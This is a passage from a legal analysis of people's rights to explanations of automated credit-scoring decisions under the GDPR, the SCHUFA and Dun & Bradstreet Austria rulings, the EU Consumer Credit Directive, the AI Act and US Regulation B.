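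The CJEU held that a company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country may not decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

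The likely compromise would not harm the loan applicant. A court might let the lender keep its weights secret but make it disclose that she would have passed without the missed payment. Someone who wanted to argue that the weight given to a missed payment was unfair would lose much more, and would need an authority willing to examine it for her.

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA. The main case concerned a man who had asked SCHUFA what information it held on him. It sent him a table of the scores for him that it had given to other firms over the previous year, with a rating for each type of data. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference (Pfitzer 2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*). An appeal court in Dresden ordered it to disclose,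 among other things, the weighting of the criteria that most influenced his score.

SCHUFA won its appeal, and the Federal Court sent the case back to Dresden together with three similar ones. But the court said that if the score counted as an automated decision, a table of ratings from "++" to "–" would not be enough. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings and how it weighed the types of data against one another. It would also have to address obvious discrepancies, such as widely differing scores. It would not have to disclose a complex formula or describe every calculation.

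The Federal Court's written judgments reject SCHUFA's general claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret, according to Rijo (2026) in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The first news had been that SCHUFA won all four appeals. SCHUFA can still argue that a particular detail deserves protection, but it has to let a court or regulator weigh that claim.

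### Only after a refusal?

SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had not established that the score had seriously affected the man. The Federal Court held that he could demand an explanation of the calculation only if another firm had relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The right to an explanation does not cover SCHUFA's "base score" if, as SCHUFA says, it shows that score only to the person concerned.

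An applicant would find it very hard to prove what happened inside a bank, so the Federal Court made her task easier. She has to show that the bureau sent a score to a firm and that an unfavourable decision followed at about the same time. A court will then presume the score was decisive unless the bureau can cast doubt on that presumption. If SCHUFA sent her score on Monday and the lender refused her on Wednesday, she would not need the lender's internal records. Pfitzer adds that six German appeal courts had demanded more from claimants.

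Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this presumption but criticises the rule that makes it necessary. She argues that people should be able to question the systems that govern their lives before those systems harm them. Under the ruling, they have to lose a loan or a flat first. Her point is a good one about the weights, since a tenant who plans to move next year might reasonably want to know whether opening a second bank account would lower his score.

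People can still look at their data under the ruling. The loan applicant could have asked for a copy of her file before she applied, found the false missed payment and had it corrected. But she could not have demanded, at that stage, an explanation of how much that entry would hurt her score. The restriction does limited harm when the problem is a mistake in the record, as long as people think to ask for their files.

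The man in the main case had also wanted to know how meaningful his score was. On this point, the Federal Court gave him less than the Dresden court had. It held that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. A bureau may therefore have to explain that short credit histories lower its scores without having to justify this by showing that people with short histories default more often.

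National law can go further. A new section on scoring in the German data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft, which lapsed, would have required bureaus to explain the most important weights and how meaningful the scores were (Blasek, 2025). SCHUFA's old scores drew on more than 250 criteria, and in spring 2026 it began to introduce a new score with twelve. A model with twelve criteria is not necessarily fair, but the bureau can describe it on a single page.

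### The fine on Uber

An €825 million fine on Uber in 2026 attracted more attention than any of these rulings. Rijo links the fine to Article 22 and gives the automated deactivation of drivers as a typical example of the decisions the article covers. The size of the fine shows how seriously European authorities now take the article, but it doesn't clarify what an explanation must contain.

Article 22 determines whether a company may leave a decision to software and which safeguards it must provide, while Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties to inform people. A company that deactivated drivers automatically, with no valid exception and no human to whom they could appeal, could break Article 22 even if it explained its decisions perfectly. Another might give drivers a proper appeal but tell them only that they had "violated the terms". A finding under Article 22 therefore does not settle how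 much a driver should learn about the signals that led the software to flag him, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the better authority on that question.

### What a lender must explain

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 contains a right designed for borrowers. Member states have to write a directive's rules into their own law, and the deadline for this one was 20 November 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on the German bill. The report dates from April 2026, so Germany missed the deadline. The new rules have applied to lenders since 20 November 2026.

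Under Article 18 of the directive, a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed her creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer if it used automated processing, and tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

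This right is easier to invoke than the one in the GDPR. The GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might argue that a loan officer looked at the file and made up her own mind. The directive applies if the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the applicant does not need to find out how much attention the officer paid.

The directive also requires the assessment itself to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. The applicant can hold the lender to this standard. If the lender counted a missed payment that never happened, she can argue that the assessment was improper as well as unfavorable to her.

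But if the lender bought the score from a bureau, it may be unable to explain the most important part, because it probably does not know how the bureau calculated the score. This was the CJEU's concern in the SCHUFA case. An applicant may then have to write to both companies. Lenders could prevent this by buying the explanation along with the score.

### Which right governs credit scoring?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 13 requires the company that develops such a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the company that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can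 understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

Both articles are meant to inform the lender and its loan officers, and neither gives the applicant any information. But a better-informed lender may treat her more sensibly. For example, an officer who knows that the score was never tested on self-employed people might look more closely at a self-employed applicant.

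Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain what role the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Those elements can include reasons that did not come from the model. If an officer refused someone because of a low score and a doubtful business plan, both would be main elements.

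The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13, 14 and 86. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter and keeps its original date. Its effect before December 2027 is open to argument, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also start later.

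Even then, Article 86 may not help borrowers, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, and that Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive is the central provision. This is persuasive for an ordinary consumer loan, since the directive covers the same refusal and requires an explanation that is in most respects at least as full.

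The claim seems too broad as a statement about all credit scoring. Article 86 gives way only "to the extent that" another right exists. Suppose a self-employed decorator applies for a loan to buy a business van, and a loan officer refuses him after considering a credit score and other factors. The directive protects consumers, so it does not cover a business loan. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply either, because the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 could then give him a right to an explanation, since he is still a natural person whom a high-risk system has assessed.

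The choice also affects whom the applicant should ask. The GDPR can require the bureau that calculated the score to answer, the directive requires the lender to, and Article 86 requires whoever used the system to. A refused applicant does not have to work out which law applies. She can write to both the lender and the bureau, asking each for her data and an explanation of the refusal, and they have to determine which law applies.

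### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone spoke of explainable AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from the 1970s, and Regulation B, which implements it, still sets the federal standard in late 2026. A lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, whether a person or a program made the decision.

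The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly bars a lender from telling an applicant only that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. It also requires the lender to give the actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if she cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. The American rule therefore requires a faithful explanation of the decision but not a justification for it.

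The commentary requires less detail than the CJEU does. It says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. The lender also does not have to say what would have changed the result.

The commentary also accepts different ways of choosing the principal reasons, and these can disagree. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another compares her with the average for all applicants. Suppose the two groups score as follows under the loan rule:

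| | Points for income | Points for missed payments | Points for credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 6 | −3 | −1 |
| Average of those who just passed | 5.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average of all applicants | 10 | −1.5 | −1 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she did better on income and lost 2.7 points on missed payments, so the missed payment comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 4 points on income and only 1.5 on missed payments, so income comes first. SHAP has the same problem with its reference cases. A lender using the second method should still list the missed payment as another principal reason, but the applicant might think that only the first reason listed mattered.

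A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more useful against a billing error. If a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. In Europe, under the SCHUFA ruling, a bureau may legally count as having made a decision and may have to explain it. An American applicant gets the reasons from the lender and the facts from the bureau, which is enough to deal with the billing error.

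Rules elsewhere are changing in different directions. Rijo notes that California's rules on automated decision-making will impose duties on businesses from January 2027. Britain, which had kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, replaced it in February 2026. The new rules generally allow significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

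### A regulatory fiction?

The main provisions on credit can be compared by what they demand and for whom:

| Provision | What it demands | Whose understanding it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | A general explanation of the logic, which the company must volunteer | People whose data the company uses |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Access to one's own data, and an explanation of an automated decision | The decision subject |
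| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation of the assessment, and a review on request | The loan applicant |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency about how to use the system and where it fails | The company that uses it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Transparency that lets people interpret and override the output | The staff who oversee it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The decision subject |
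| Regulation B | An explanation in the form of principal reasons | The loan applicant |

None of these expressly requires a justification. Górski thinks that without one, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper by reporting average weights or simply mentioning that an AI system was involved, and consumers are no better off. Most borrowers are likely to struggle with the results of explanation methods, since even lawyers who took part in research on these methods did not know what to make of them, and tax lawyers found them completely unlike the material they normally work with.

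He doesn't think new legislation is necessary, because courts can read "explanation" in the existing laws broadly enough to include the kind of reasoned account people expect from a judge. He points out that the directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. European data protection guidelines also recommend telling people why the company considers certain types of data relevant. Berlin's data protection authority has already required a company to justify an automated decision.

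The argument from the directive's wording is the weakest of these. The "effects" of processing on a decision are how the processing changed it, and a lender can describe those changes without justifying them. The guidelines offer better support, because a lender that has to say why missed payments are pertinent must give at least the beginning of a justification, such as that people who have missed payments default more often. Górski's strongest argument is that consumers have a right to contest decisions and need a justification they can dispute.

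The courts have accepted part of his argument. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already forbids sending people a formula as an explanation, the practice that best fits his charge. The judgment also ties the explanation to the right to contest, as he does. But the CJEU derived from this a right to understand the reasons that led to a decision, and the German Federal Court has since refused to extend that right to the soundness of the scoring model. Letting every borrower demand a full defence of the lender's rule would be hard to reconcile with that refusal.

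A narrower version of Górski's reading fits the case law better. Under it, the lender would have to state the facts it relied on, the standard it applied and why those facts are relevant to repayment. The applicant's notice would need only one more sentence, such as "We count missed payments because borrowers who have missed one are more likely to miss others." She could then reply that she has never missed a payment and enclose the receipt as evidence.

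She could not judge from a letter whether the sentence is true or whether it supports a penalty of three points, but a regulator could. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they process data lawfully and fairly, and the AI Act lets the authorities that supervise the market see a system's source code under certain conditions. So lenders may still have to justify their rules, but to officials, who will ask only if they have the staff or if somebody complains.
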